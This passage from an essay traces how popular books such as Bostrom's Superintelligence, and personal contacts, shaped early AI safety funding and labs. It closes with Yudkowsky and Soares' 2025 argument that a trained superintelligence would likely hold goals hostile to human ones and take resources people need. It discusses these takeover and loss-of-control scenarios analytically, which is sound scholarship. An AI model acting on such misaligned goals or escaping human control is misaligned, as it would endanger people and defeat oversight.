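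Worry about superintelligence clearly influenced where donors' money went in 2015, even though most published research followed the problems of systems that people could already build. In the Future of Life Institute's first programme, 36 per cent of the money went to strategy for advanced AI and to keeping advanced or self-modifying agents under control, which were problems that no existing system posed at the time.

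### The older community and personal contact

Warnings about machines escaping control were decades old by 2014. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave one in 1960 (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*), and I. J. Good's paper followed in 1965. By 2013 the community around MIRI and Bostrom's institute had produced many of the ideas that researchers would use, and Russell's work on inverse reinforcement learning was older still. The technical agenda would probably have been much the same without any of the popular books.

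However, this community still had little money or academic standing after more than a decade of making its case. Barrat's *Our Final Invention* presented similar arguments to the public in 2013 with little visible effect on research. *Superintelligence* had the advantages of an Oxford professor as its author and a more careful argument, but it also came out just after Google bought DeepMind, when readers had more reason to take the subject seriously. Comparing the two books can't show which of these differences mattered most.

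Personal contact also often came before the book, as it did for Karnofsky, Amodei, Steinhardt and Hassabis. But contact and reading can reinforce each other. Karnofsky had known MIRI's arguments for years before the reception of Bostrom's version helped change his mind.

It is more useful to ask what would have happened if one cause had been missing than to look for the percentage of the field that the books caused. Percentages are misleading when an outcome needed several causes at once. Suppose Musk would have given his $10 million only if he was worried about AI and respected researchers were willing to work on the problem. Removing either condition would have prevented the gift, so the full $10 million could be credited to each, for a total of $20 million.

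Without *Superintelligence*, Open Philanthropy would probably still have funded some AI safety research, because it had begun investigating the subject in January 2014. Karnofsky's doubts might have taken longer to overcome. Musk and Altman would still have distrusted Google, though they might have worried less about human extinction. DeepMind's victory at Go in 2016 would still have drawn attention to AI. A reasonable but untestable guess is that the first large grants would have come a year or two later.

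Even a short delay might have had lasting effects, because OpenAI hired its first researchers in December 2015 and the people who joined laboratories early helped decide what those laboratories studied. Removing *Life 3.0* or either of the TED talks on superintelligence would probably have changed much less. The first institutes, grants and agendas were in place before *Life 3.0* and Harris's talk, and nobody has traced a grant or laboratory to Bostrom's talk.

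### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. Like Bostrom, they warn that a superintelligence would want resources that people need. But their argument starts from how AI is trained today, not from a programmer who writes down a goal. Developers adjust billions of weights they cannot interpret, and a system that pursues goals tends to do better on the tasks they set. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such a system's goals are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human values.

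They compare the result to a game against the chess program Stockfish, which a person can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. The comparison shows that a forecast can be sound without the details. But the rules of chess give the players opposite goals, whereas people who doubt the book's conclusion dispute that a superintelligence would have to be an opponent. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had reviewed Barrat's book twelve years earlier, again thought the subject worrying, "but not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest".

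Bostrom wanted more people to work on the control problem. Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to stop large-scale development of general AI, perhaps with an exception for specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers cannot carry out that proposal by choosing different topics, so Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book mainly for the public and governments. By 2025 AI safety researchers had their own university centres, company teams and research agendas, and few of them needed a trade book to decide what to study.

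This book also came after a change had taken place. MIRI, where both men worked, had turned from technical research to communication and policy in 2024. The Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence about a month after publication, but in 2023 it had already asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs.
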